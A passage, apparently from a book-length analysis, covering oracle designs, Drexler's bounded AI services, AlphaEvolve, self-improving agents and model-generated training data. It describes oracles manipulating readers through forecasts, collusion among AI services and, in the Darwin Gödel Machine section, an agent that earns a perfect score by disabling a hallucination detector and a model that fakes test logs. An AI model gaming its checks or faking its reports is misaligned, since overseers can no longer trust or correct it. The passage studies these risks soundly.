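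Another is to ask about a world without advanced AI. The prompt could describe a disaster that has destroyed the chip factories, or even a nuclear war after which the surviving researchers carry on for decades. This makes new AI systems less likely, but the prompt itself becomes harder to believe. Let q be the probability, in the model's estimate, that a misaligned superintelligence already exists and can fake whatever the prompt describes, and let r be the probability that those events happen without one. The chance that the text comes from the superintelligence is then

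q / (q + (1 − q) × r)

If q is one in a thousand and r is one in a hundred, the probability of an AI author is about 9 per cent. If the combination of war and medical breakthrough has a probability of only one in 100,000, the probability of an AI author rises to 99 per cent. A prompt meant to exclude AI can therefore make an AI author nearly certain. Training the model only on old texts would reduce q, but the institute would lose all the recent biology.

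The director could also divide the research into small, plausible questions and run them separately. If each run has an independent 1 per cent chance of imitating a misaligned system, 100 runs have a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once. The staff also cannot safely feed the results of one run into the next, because a year of research that appears overnight is further evidence that an AI wrote it.

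A stricter version limits the possible answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers that its users have judged safe. The institute might list 32 research projects and ask which is most promising, so the answer would convey 5 bits of information. The oracle couldn't recommend running it as an agent unless someone had put that option on the list. To score the choice, the institute could fund the recommended project alongside one picked at random and compare the results. If a question has 1,024 possible answers, the staff can't safely ask two oracles for half of the answer each unless they can check and score one half before asking for the other. Two halves that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. The larger drawback is that people have to think of the projects themselves, while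 the director wanted a plan that nobody at the institute could think of.

### Answers that nobody reads

Predictions can also change the events they describe. If the system forecasts that a drug trial will fail, the funders may withdraw and cause it to fail. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a forecast of falling share prices that causes a sell-off. A model that selects its forecasts for accuracy may favour those that make themselves come true, or those that make the world more predictable. More predictable worlds aren't generally good, because human behaviour would be easiest to predict if everyone were dead.

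Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the reward for doing this. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, which they call erasures, nobody sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the event and scores it. On all other occasions the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. If F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, one suitable reward is

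R = −I × (F − o)²

The oracle earns the most reward on average by giving the expected value of F in an erasure, where its answer can't influence F. A manipulative answer gains nothing because the oracle gets no reward for an answer that somebody reads.

They tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company earned a fixed amount. If people did see it, the company earned 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the prediction. So if a company's fixed amount was 6 and people saw a prediction of 6, it earned 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of published predictions could have scored perfectly by predicting 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to answer 6. Its error fell to zero when its predictions were erased unread, but not when people read them, because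 it was predicting what the companies would earn if nobody did.

This design rules out the director's original question. A machine could score an unread plan only by carrying it out, which is the outcome everyone wants to avoid. The director has to ask a question whose answer an automatic system can mark, such as the result of a specified treatment, and the institute has to run the trial whenever an erasure occurs. In his 2019 announcement *Contest*, which offered $1,000 for good questions, Armstrong acknowledges that users can no longer ask whatever they like or hold long discussions to clarify terms. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions used the oracle to predict what people would produce if they did some difficult work themselves. The director could ask what the institute's team would write after a year on the problem. If an erasure occurs, the team does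 the year's work; otherwise it reads the prediction immediately. This could save a lot of time, but the answer would be no better than the team's own work.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that confines erasures to the system's planning model, so nobody has to hide real answers. *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* defends the basic idea as a way to separate training from use, since the system learns only from answers that people don't read. In *Counterfactual Oracles*, Wei Dai worried that training might not produce a system that pursues only its score in the current episode. If it also pursues later scores, it again has an incentive to manipulate readers.

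Other predictors are a further problem. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) notes that building one oracle is evidence that more could exist. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a model might then predict the effects of other models' forecasts, including forecasts of its own answer, even if nobody reads that answer. They conclude that the prompt probably has to describe a world with no powerful AI, which brings back the problem of improbable prompts.

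### What a careful user can prevent

The remaining safeguard is human checking, which can prevent the failures that happen only if somebody is careless. A plan that openly proposes an agent does nothing until the director approves it, and the director can stop asking for work beyond the model's ability. The staff can also heed Armstrong and O'Rourke's warning against asking a second oracle the same question after the first oracle's answer has been erased. The first oracle might predict that they will do this, and its answer would then take the second oracle's influence into account.

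Care helps less when a plan has a misleading label or a paper's real source is a predicted misaligned system. The director may read every line and see only good biology. Hubinger and colleagues considered accepting only proofs that a machine can check, but few useful answers come in that form, and a cure for pancreatic cancer does not. For other answers, their working assumption is that even looking at the output of a predicted malign superintelligence is fatal. That is more pessimistic than the evidence requires, since an institute can test a drug on cells and animals before giving it to people. These tests show whether the drug works, but they may reveal nothing about what the accompanying software does.

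Careful users can also make a forecast come true. An investor who hears that a share price will fall is better off selling, even if all the investors would have preferred to ignore the forecast. The original answer to the director creates a similar problem among institutes. Even if the director understands it and refuses to run the agent, running it still has a 40 per cent chance of success, compared with 10 per cent for the next best option, and any other institute with a similar system can ask the same question.

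## Drexler's proposal to run AI research as bounded services

The director of the cancer institute ran into trouble by asking one system for a complete plan. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argues that nobody needs to do this. Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at the Oxford institute where Armstrong worked. He considers the worry that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. He replies that cancer research consists of many jobs, such as developing techniques, running experiments, modelling cells and allocating money. Separate AI systems could do these jobs while regulators and legislatures kept their present powers.

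Drexler proposes running AI research as a set of bounded services. He defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. A service is bounded if it has a defined scope, a budget and an end. "Comprehensive AI services" (CAIS) is his term for a collection of services that can together do any task, including developing new services. His slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, define research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate". If AI can eventually do every human task, it can do every task in AI research, and the argument does not require one system to do them all.

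Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes the core idea as looking at how people will develop general intelligence, instead of assuming that a superintelligent agent will appear at some point. The forecast is therefore based on how developers already work, and a change in their methods would be evidence for or against it.

### One improvement, step by step

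Suppose a company wants a model that writes code with fewer errors at the same running cost. Drexler describes the stages of development only in general terms, so the details in this table are invented.

| Service | What it receives | What its score depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a design | Results of earlier designs and a limit on computing cost | Performance of the designs once someone trains them |
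| Generate data | A list of programming skills and some sample exercises | Correct and varied exercises for the money |
| Train | The design, the exercises and a number of chip-hours | Errors remaining when the chip-hours run out |
| Test | The finished model and a set of secret problems | Real faults found, minus false alarms |
| Compare | Test results for the old and new models | Agreement between its ranking and later performance in use |
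| Release | The winning model and conditions that people have set | An exact copy of the tested model on every machine |

The company then installs the new model in the services that write code, including those that propose designs and run the training. If each round makes training 10 per cent more efficient, ten rounds make it about 2.6 times as efficient (1.1¹⁰). The technology improves recursively, but no system improves itself. Each service's goal lasts no longer than its own part of one round, and only the people who keep starting new rounds have a long-term goal.

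The first row depends on how the proposal service is scored. If it scored a point whenever the company adopted one of its designs, training would reward exaggeration. Drexler would prevent this by scoring advice on the assumption that someone follows it, as with the mislabelled plans for the cancer institute. He concedes that the market may reward persuasion anyway, because the advice that sells best is often the most appealing.

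Drexler argues that stronger optimisation can make a service safer, because optimising a system for one task can make it less capable at others, just as a racing car can't carry a busload of passengers. If the score also counts computing costs, optimisation should strip out whatever doesn't help with the task, leaving the components of the research chain with what Drexler calls "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This works only for bounded tasks. Drexler's example of an unbounded task is maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. A system given that task and internet access could bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid to cause one.

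People stay involved, but mostly outside the loop. Drexler distinguishes participation, which means doing some of the steps and may cause delay, from guidance and monitoring. Guidance sets objectives and assesses results, while monitoring looks for signs of trouble, such as an odd use of resources, so that someone can intervene. Both can happen while the next round runs, so under Amdahl's law they slow the work only a little. But if monitoring never delays the work, people will sometimes discover a fault after the faulty model has helped build its replacement.

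### An agent made to order

If research can work like this, rapid progress doesn't require an agent as the researcher. In Drexler's account, agents are "useful products, not necessary components" of AI research, whereas many accounts of runaway AI involve a machine with its own goals that rewrites itself until nobody can control it. He also thinks people would have little reason to order a dangerous, self-directed agent if a set of services could already provide what they wanted, such as a spacecraft design or a medical treatment. This bears directly on the third premise of the deferral argument, that someone will want agents and can use the tools to build them.

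Drexler's proposal still allows weakly agentic systems to build strongly agentic ones, because a comprehensive set of services includes building agents. Instead of asking for fewer coding errors, the company in the example could ask for a system that pursues an objective for a year and works around obstacles. Each service would do the same job as before, with a different list of skills and different test problems, and the resulting system would have a long-term goal even though none of the services had one.

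Drexler acknowledges that AI services would lower the barriers to building general, self-directed agents, and that so many people want to build them that it will probably happen "unless actively prevented". He also sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and warns that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

Drexler hopes that superintelligent services will come before superintelligent agents, because people could then use the services to prepare. He imagines AI attackers and defenders competing in simulations that favour the attackers. Governments or others would then install defences with a wide margin of safety, watch for dangerous physical capabilities and block them. A very intelligent agent that appeared in such a world would have no great advantage over the systems around it.

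Drexler calls this an abstract sketch, and it needs a great deal of cooperation in the time available. It also fits awkwardly with his prediction that fast, automated research could open a wide gap between the leading developer and everyone else. If the leader builds the agent, the rest of the world may not have services good enough to contain it. His proposal shows how the research could remain tool-like, but the safety of the result still depends on whether the argument's fourth premise, that nothing will stop agents in time, is true.

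### The advantage of seeing the whole problem

Richard Ngo wrote *Comments on CAIS* (2019) after several conversations with Drexler. He found it plausible that AI services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do everything. His main objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weaker ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

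His example was the essay he was writing, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on wide background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and then pass that understanding to another that did the writing. The coding company could have the same problem. If the new model failed on dates before 1970 because of a shortcut in the exercises, a researcher who had worked on both the data and the tests might see the connection at once, but the testing service in the table never receives the exercises.

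Ngo accepts that an advanced system will have parts, but he argues that people aren't clever enough to choose the best ones, so a system that learns its own internal divisions will outperform one whose divisions people have to specify or even understand. Having parts also doesn't make a system safe. If any useful piece of computation counted as a service, each lobe of the brain would be a service, and a person would still have long-term goals.

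In his report, Drexler had already answered critics who told him that dividing a general system into specialised ones would be expensive. He replied that engineers build large systems from components that already work, rather than starting with a whole mind and cutting it up. He also asked what it would mean to train a single system to converse, drive and do AI research, since it was unclear what inputs it would receive or how it would be scored. A car trained only on roads would rarely encounter a child chasing a ball, which is common in playgrounds, so it would do better with a component that had learned about people elsewhere.

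Language models have since provided an answer to his question about the score. Predicting the next piece of text is a single objective, and training on it improves conversation, translation and programming together. The 2023 post *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that the report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The report had given the post's author the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task in the economy. A commenter on the post went further and saw a trend towards one huge system that acts as a unit, with GPT-4 already more unified than Drexler's writing would suggest. Ngo had expected something like this, because he thought that if many services needed the same mental faculties, it would be more efficient to merge them.

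Drexler reviewed his own report in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He acknowledged that language models were far from anything he had anticipated, but thought his abstract model of how people develop and organise AI fitted reality "quite well".

This defence is partly right, because a bounded task doesn't require a specialised model. The company could use copies of one general model for every task in the table, giving each copy its own instructions, files and time limit, and erasing its working memory afterwards. That would keep the tasks separate but weaken two of Drexler's safeguards. Optimisation would no longer remove abilities a task doesn't need, so the copy that tests a model could also design one. The services would also be worse at checking one another. Drexler argued that collusion between AI systems gets harder as they become more numerous and more varied in knowledge,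 abilities and roles. Copies of one model would have different roles but the same abilities, and probably the same blind spots.

Drexler also had a fallback for a powerful general system that nobody trusts. It would compete with other systems to write the most compact program that can learn a wide range of tasks, such as translation, vision and theorem proving, from supplied data. The score would penalise length so heavily that the program had no room for knowledge of the world or a plan to take it over. Developers could then train this "learning kernel" on data of their choice. This would give them a clean start, but the later training could still produce unwanted goals.

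### When bounded research could compete

Something also has to decide which services to use and in what order. Ngo thought this overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and very long training episodes, because it would have to carry out and monitor complicated plans. It could then use the other services for its own goals, even if each service was limited. He guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services as well, in which case they disagree about how much that division would reduce performance.

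People could oversee the systems instead. Drexler expects machines to take over decisions that must be made quickly, such as launching defensive missiles, but he thinks strategy leaves time for people to choose. He argues that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and that senior people rarely give up authority willingly. Ngo replied that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on the AI's advice. He expected companies to merge their narrow systems into one that makes the decisions, perhaps with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

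A careful developer can accept more inefficiency if it causes a one-off delay than if it causes a lasting reduction in speed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival's unified system doubles the efficiency of its AI every six months. In two years the rival improves 16-fold. A developer whose bounded services make progress at four-fifths of that rate improves about 9-fold, and after four years the figures are 256 and 84. A month spent designing the connections between services would put the developer a month behind, but that lag would not grow. A lasting slowdown of a fifth would probably be too much for a company in a close race, unless laws or insurers imposed similar burdens on its rivals.

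The penalty for dividing the work should be small when a program can check each result quickly. If a new piece of code gives the right answers in half the time, the next service needs the code but not the reasoning that led to it. It also helps if each task takes much longer than handing it over. The penalty is larger when nobody can judge a result for months, or when success depends on connecting facts from different stages, as with the dates before 1970.

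Deciding what to study over the next year is the hardest part of AI research to put into a bounded service, because the decision is itself a long-term plan. People can keep making it with little loss of progress while their judgement is about as good as the system's. If the system becomes much better at choosing, the developer must either accept slower progress or let the system plan the whole year. Drexler proposes a compromise in which the system offers several research programmes and people pick one. This leaves people in charge only while they understand the options well enough to sometimes reject the one the system ranks highest.

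## AlphaEvolve and programs that search for better agents

Evolutionary search with a language model is a form of bounded AI research that requires a quick, automatic way to check each result. The model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the search continues from the versions that scored well. Developers have used this method to make AI training cheaper and to design agents.

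### The loop

The algorithm fits into a few lines:

```
archive = [starting program and its score]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent = a program from the archive, usually one with a high score
    change = the language model's suggestion for improving parent
    child  = parent with the change applied
    score  = result of running the test on child
    if child passes the entry rule: add child and score to archive
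return the program with the highest score
```

Ordinary code handles selection, both choosing a parent and deciding whether to keep the child. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a project on computing with encrypted data, only correct programs with top scores go back into the archive, while other searches keep almost any program that runs. A weak program can be worth keeping because it may contain an idea that becomes useful several changes later.

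*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the language model as supplying variation, as mutation does in biology. The programs can improve without the model having a lasting goal, just as a species can adapt through mutations that have no aim. Each call starts from a fresh prompt and ends once the model has written its change, and the model need not remember the last call or expect another. The archive holds all the memory, and the user's test determines what counts as progress.

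The loop has somewhat more agency than a single call, since it can keep increasing one number for weeks. But it is still only weakly agentic, because the user chose the number, the loop can change only the program it was given, and it stops when the money runs out.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's system for improving programs with language models. The user marks the lines of code that the system may change and writes a test that scores each program with one or more numbers. The prompt contains the current program along with several earlier ones and their scores. A fast Gemini model makes many suggestions, and a stronger one occasionally makes better ones. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, changed 10 to 20 lines at most, needed millions of suggestions and gained nothing from larger models. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and needs only thousands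 of suggestions. Results were clearly worse when Novikov and colleagues kept showing the model the original program instead of its improved descendants, or when they used only a small model. AlphaEvolve should therefore improve as language models do, even if the rest of the system stays the same.

### Cheaper computing at Google

One early use was scheduling in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while it still has processors free, and those processors then sit idle. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that gives each suitable machine a score for each new job. Let c be the fraction of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the fraction of its free memory. The winning rule was

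score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Suppose a job would use half the free processors on each of two machines. On the first it would also use half the free memory, so the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On the second it would use only a tenth of the free memory, so the score is −(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5) = −5.8. The scheduler prefers the first machine because the job would use equal shares of its free processors and memory. Google tested the rule in a simulator and then installed it everywhere. It recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. Engineers chose the rule over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning partly because they can read all of it.

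AlphaEvolve also worked on kernels, the small, heavily used programs that carry out basic operations on a chip. To multiply large matrices, a kernel divides them into blocks, and the best block size depends on the matrices and the chip. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix sizes from real use, gave half to the search and kept the other half for a final test. The resulting rule for choosing block sizes made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average than the rule that experts had written. This cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, so Gemini, as part of AlphaEvolve, had helped to speed up its own training. The search took days, compared with several months of engineering according to the white paper, or weeks according to Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

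The 23 per cent kernel speedup shortened training by only 1 per cent because, by Amdahl's law, the kernel's share of training time limits the overall saving. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast saves about 19 per cent of its own time, so this one must have taken up only about 5 per cent of training. In another test, AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a kernel for the central operation of language models, by 32 per cent in one important configuration.

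Google limited what could go wrong in these projects. The scheduling rule only ranks machines that another program has already found suitable, and a bad block size makes a multiplication slower but not incorrect. For FlashAttention, the system compared each version with the original on random inputs, and experts then checked the final code.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that engineers routinely use the system to design the company's next AI chips, and that it found better rules for managing cached data in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. Its first contribution to a chip, in 2025, was to remove unnecessary bits from a circuit, which other design software would have caught anyway. A year later Google DeepMind described an AlphaEvolve circuit design that was counterintuitive but efficient enough to build into the next chip.

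Google began selling AlphaEvolve to everyone in July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used it to try nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks and doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines. Google chose this example as the seller, and such large gains are probably easier to find in code that engineers have optimised less than Gemini's code.

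A 1 per cent saving in training time is weak evidence on its own for the deferral argument's second premise, that tools greatly speed up AI research. Fifty such savings would cut training time by about 40 per cent, but someone would have to find all fifty. The saving in engineers' time matters more, because it lets them optimise parts of the system that nobody previously had months to spare for.

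### Scoring agents instead of kernels

An agent's scaffold is also a program, so the same loop can improve it. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, were among the first to search over complete agent designs written as code. GPT-4 read an archive of earlier designs and wrote a new one, which the system tested and added to the archive. The designs ran on GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, and the search lasted 25 or 30 rounds.

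On mathematics questions in several languages, the best discovered design got 53.4 per cent right, compared with 39.0 for the best of seven designs by people. On reading comprehension, the scores were 79.4 and 65.8 out of 100. On graduate-level science, they were 34.6 and 31.6 per cent, but each figure is uncertain by about three points, so the difference could be chance. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked the scientific knowledge, which no arrangement of calls to it could supply. Some designs also worked with other models. One found using GPT-3.5 solved 48.3 per cent of a set of visual puzzles when run with Claude Sonnet, compared with 39.3 for the best human design.

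These systems were barely agents. A typical one produced several answers to a question, criticised them from different viewpoints, combined the best and stopped.

The Darwin Gödel Machine works on systems with more agency. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. It starts with a simple coding agent, made up of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each round, OpenAI's o1 reads the log of a task that an agent failed and proposes one improvement. The agent then makes that change to a copy of its own code. The loop tests the copy and keeps it if it can still edit code.

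High-scoring agents are more likely to become parents, but less so once they have many working descendants. If an agent solves a share α of the tasks and has n such children, its weight in the draw is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5 if it has no children and 0.1 if it has four. An agent that solves a fifth of the tasks and has no children has a weight of about 0.05, so the loop will occasionally return to it.

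Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, rose from 20 to 50 per cent of tasks solved. The final best agent had gained more precise editing tools and a routine that made several attempts and chose the best. Zhang and colleagues also ran a search on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, and repeated both searches with parts of the method removed.

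| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Parent is always the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made every change, the search still reached 39 per cent on SWE-bench. Nineteen of the 30 points therefore required no self-improvement, and the other 11 are the evidence that better agents also make better changes. The full run cost about $22,000 and the fixed-editor run about $10,000, so the comparison isn't quite even, but the fixed editor's gains levelled off early and more money might not have helped much. The archive seems to have mattered even more than self-improvement, since a search that always built on the newest agent hardly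 improved.

The headline scores are somewhat too high. The best agent solved 30.7 per cent of the tasks on the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with 38 per cent on the sample, while the starting agent did about equally well on both. Such a drop is expected because a search that picks the best of many agents on a small sample selects partly for luck. The evidence that the improvements carry over to other models is mixed. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench design raised the score from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent. The Polyglot design, which the search had developed with a different model, added only about one point when Zhang and colleagues ran it with either Claude model.

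Even so, the $22,000 price matters for the third premise, that someone can use the tools to build agents. A small company could afford it, and Zhang and colleagues published their code. But the result was only a more capable weak agent. A person still gave it one task at a time, and none of its improvements gave it a goal that outlasted the task.

### A perfect score for a broken detector

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a false log of passing tests without running any. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account of the system the company developed with the University of British Columbia, explains that the log then became part of the model's context, so the model later treated its code as tested.

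Zhang and colleagues tried to use the loop to fix this. They had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. If the model's own text contained the markers, it was imitating a tool, and the agent lost points. Over 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with honest methods, after a series of changes that included deleting imaginary tool calls from the output. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes because it had stopped writing the markers, although it had been instructed not to do this. The model could still invent test runs, but without the markers the detector could not catch them.

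A change that disables the detector gets the highest score whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone, and the loop then favours that agent as a parent. The mislabelled plan for the cancer institute also came from a score that rewarded the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents, having found that cheating was more common when the code was visible. They caught the disabled detector by reading the changes recorded in the archive, which is manageable for 150 short changes but would be much harder for many thousands.

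The experiment is also evidence about whether tools will make agents safer. People can score a safety property in the same way as a coding skill, and the honest agent shows that this can work. But the search optimises the detector's output, so a safety score is only as reliable as the detector.

### Search that changes its own methods

In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could rewrite themselves but not the rule for choosing parents. Getting better at their tasks also made them better at changing themselves only because both were coding. An agent that improved at marking essays, for example, would not become better at rewriting its own program. *Hyperagents* (2026) removes this restriction by combining the part that does the task and the part that makes changes in a single program, all of which the agent can edit. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this approach with gains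 in several fields.

The best SWE-bench agent in the 2025 study had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents, so an agent's score is an imperfect guide to what its descendants will achieve. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which instead rates an agent by all its descendants. The same survey covers Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share their experience. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists 31 representative works from 2025 and 2026 on agents that improve themselves and on the code around models. Sakana AI has founded a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, and Riethmüller reports in *AIs that program themselves* that its four-phase programme extends to fully autonomous AI research.

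The proposer can also be an agent. *AVO* (2026) improves attention kernels by replacing the single call to a language model with a general coding agent that runs commands, consults documentation and remembers every earlier edit and test result throughout the search. The user still sets the agent's goal, which ends with the job but lasts for the whole search instead of one suggestion. AlphaEvolve had shown that kernel research doesn't need such an agent, but developers tried one anyway, much as Gwern expected.

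### The score decides what comes out

A search for a better coding agent has the same structure as a search for a faster kernel. A user who wants a faster kernel supplies a block-size rule and a way to time the kernel, and replacing these with a scaffold and a set of programming tasks produces a more capable agent instead. The language model makes the same kind of suggestion in both cases.

This makes it hard to permit the tool while forbidding its use for building agents. Google's customers run the test on their own machines and send back only the scores. Google still supplies the new versions of the program, so it could check them for scaffolds and refuse to continue. Nobody can do that with *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version of the loop that also works with open-weight models. It equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

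Strong agents are harder to produce this way because scoring a behaviour takes at least as long as the behaviour itself. If a task takes an hour, 80 rounds with two agents running at a time take 40 hours. If developers wanted to select agents that pursue a goal for a year, the same search would take 40 years. They could use shorter tasks or a simulation that runs faster than real time, and hope that agents which persist for a day also persist for a year. A search might also select for persistence unintentionally if agents that work around obstacles score higher, but none of these studies measured that.

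### What the loop needs from people

The method only works where a program can judge the result. Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that need manual experiments, which rules out much of science. Writing that program can also be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that would lead it to valid solutions. In Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius's article, the head of engineering at the software company JetBrains similarly says, "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

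Each test must also take little enough money and computing to be repeated. Scoring one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing to test each version of a program, but a full-scale test of a new training method takes far more. Researchers can test such ideas on small models instead, as Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch does, but someone then has to judge which results will hold for large ones. Here the second premise still depends on human judgement and computing power.

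In all these searches, the underlying model stayed the same while the code around it improved. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what their system can achieve, and that newer models often need less elaborate scaffolds, so some of the gains may be temporary. They suggest letting the agent rewrite its own training script, but didn't try it because training a model costs too much. AlphaEvolve affects later models by making Gemini cheaper to train, but people decide when to replace the model inside it. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* gives Gemini 2.5 Flash as the default for searches that began before 30 June 2026 and a version of Gemini 4 for those from 26 October. A search already under way keeps its old model. If the model lacks an ability that no scaffold can make up for, that ability has to come from training, and developers now use earlier models for parts of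 that work too.

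## How models helped train agents in Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2

The internet contains plenty of finished text but few complete records of people using software over many steps. Developers who train agents can pay people to write tasks and grade attempts, but this is slow and expensive, so they have given more and more of the work to existing models, starting with the grading.

In 2022, developers usually trained chatbots on human preferences. People compared pairs of answers, often tens of thousands of them, and a preference model learned to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trained the chatbot to give answers that the preference model scored highly. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced the people who judged harmfulness with a model, guided by a "constitution" of 16 principles about harm that they wrote. A chatbot first answered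 a prompt designed to elicit something harmful, criticised its answer using one principle and rewrote it. A model fine-tuned on the rewrites then gave two answers to each prompt. A separate model was given a multiple-choice question asking which answer was less harmful according to a principle. Its probabilities for "A" and "B" became the label, so if it gave A 0.8, the preference model learned to favour A to about that degree.

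Models supplied all 182,831 comparisons about harm, and people supplied the 135,296 about helpfulness. In tests by crowdworkers, chatbots trained on the model-generated labels were less harmful than equally helpful chatbots trained on human labels. With too much of this training, chatbots answered most hostile prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The preference model evidently scored such phrases highly, so reinforcement learning led the chatbots to use them habitually.

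The judging model was usually a base model, and the product was only a chatbot. Three years later, developers were using models in similar ways to train agents.

### A simulated box office for Kimi K2

In July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open-weight model designed to work as an agent. The technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes how the company used simulation to generate tens of thousands of demonstrations of tool use. An invented example, in which an agent books theatre tickets for a school, shows how this works.

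For the pipeline's first step, Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub, all written for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. It also generated more than 20,000 synthetic tools by dividing broad fields, such as financial trading, into narrower uses and writing tools for each. For a theatre, one tool might list performances, another show free seats and a third book them. A synthetic tool is only a specification of its inputs and outputs, so these tools wouldn't be connected to a real theatre.

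The pipeline then makes an agent by combining some tools with instructions, such as those for a box-office assistant, and writes tasks for it. In the example, a teacher wants 31 seats at a weekday matinee for at most £400, and one pupil uses a wheelchair. Each task comes with a rubric, which is a set of written criteria for what counts as success, how the agent should use its tools and what to check along the way. Here, the rubric might require the agent to ask about access before booking, stay within the budget and report the correct total.

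A language model plays the teacher, with a personality and a writing style. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) describes a similar method for small models, in which the simulated user has information the agent lacks. With that method, the teacher might mention the wheelchair only if the agent asks. A simulator stands in for the theatre's software. It tracks what has happened, so a seat the agent books is no longer free, and it makes some requests fail so that the agent has to recover.

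Finally, another model grades the whole exchange against the rubric. The pipeline throws away attempts that fall short, and Moonshot fine-tuned Kimi K2 on the rest. This fine-tuning trained Kimi K2 to imitate the successful bookings by predicting each step.

The quality of the demonstrations depends on both the grader and how often agents succeed. Suppose the grader accepts 90 per cent of good attempts and 10 per cent of bad ones. If agents succeed 60 per cent of the time, about 7 per cent of the accepted attempts are bad. If they succeed only 10 per cent of the time, the grader accepts 9 good and 9 bad attempts out of every 100, so half of the demonstrations are bad. A grader that works well on easy tasks may therefore be useless for selecting demonstrations of hard ones.

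Moonshot used real software where it thought simulation wasn't faithful enough, mainly for coding. It built environments from problems and fixes on GitHub and ran each project's tests on the agent's code, with more than 10,000 sandboxes (isolated computing environments) running at once. For creative writing and other work that no program can check, Kimi K2 compared pairs of its own answers against rubrics, and its preferences became the reward. Moonshot kept retraining this judgement on tasks with checkable answers, hoping the accuracy would carry over to the work that programs can't check.

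Moonshot also used a model to rewrite factual pretraining documents in different styles, so that Kimi K2 could train on the same facts repeatedly without memorising the wording. An early version of Kimi K2 answered 23.8 per cent of questions on a factual quiz correctly after ten passes over the original text, and 28.9 per cent after one pass over ten rewritten versions.

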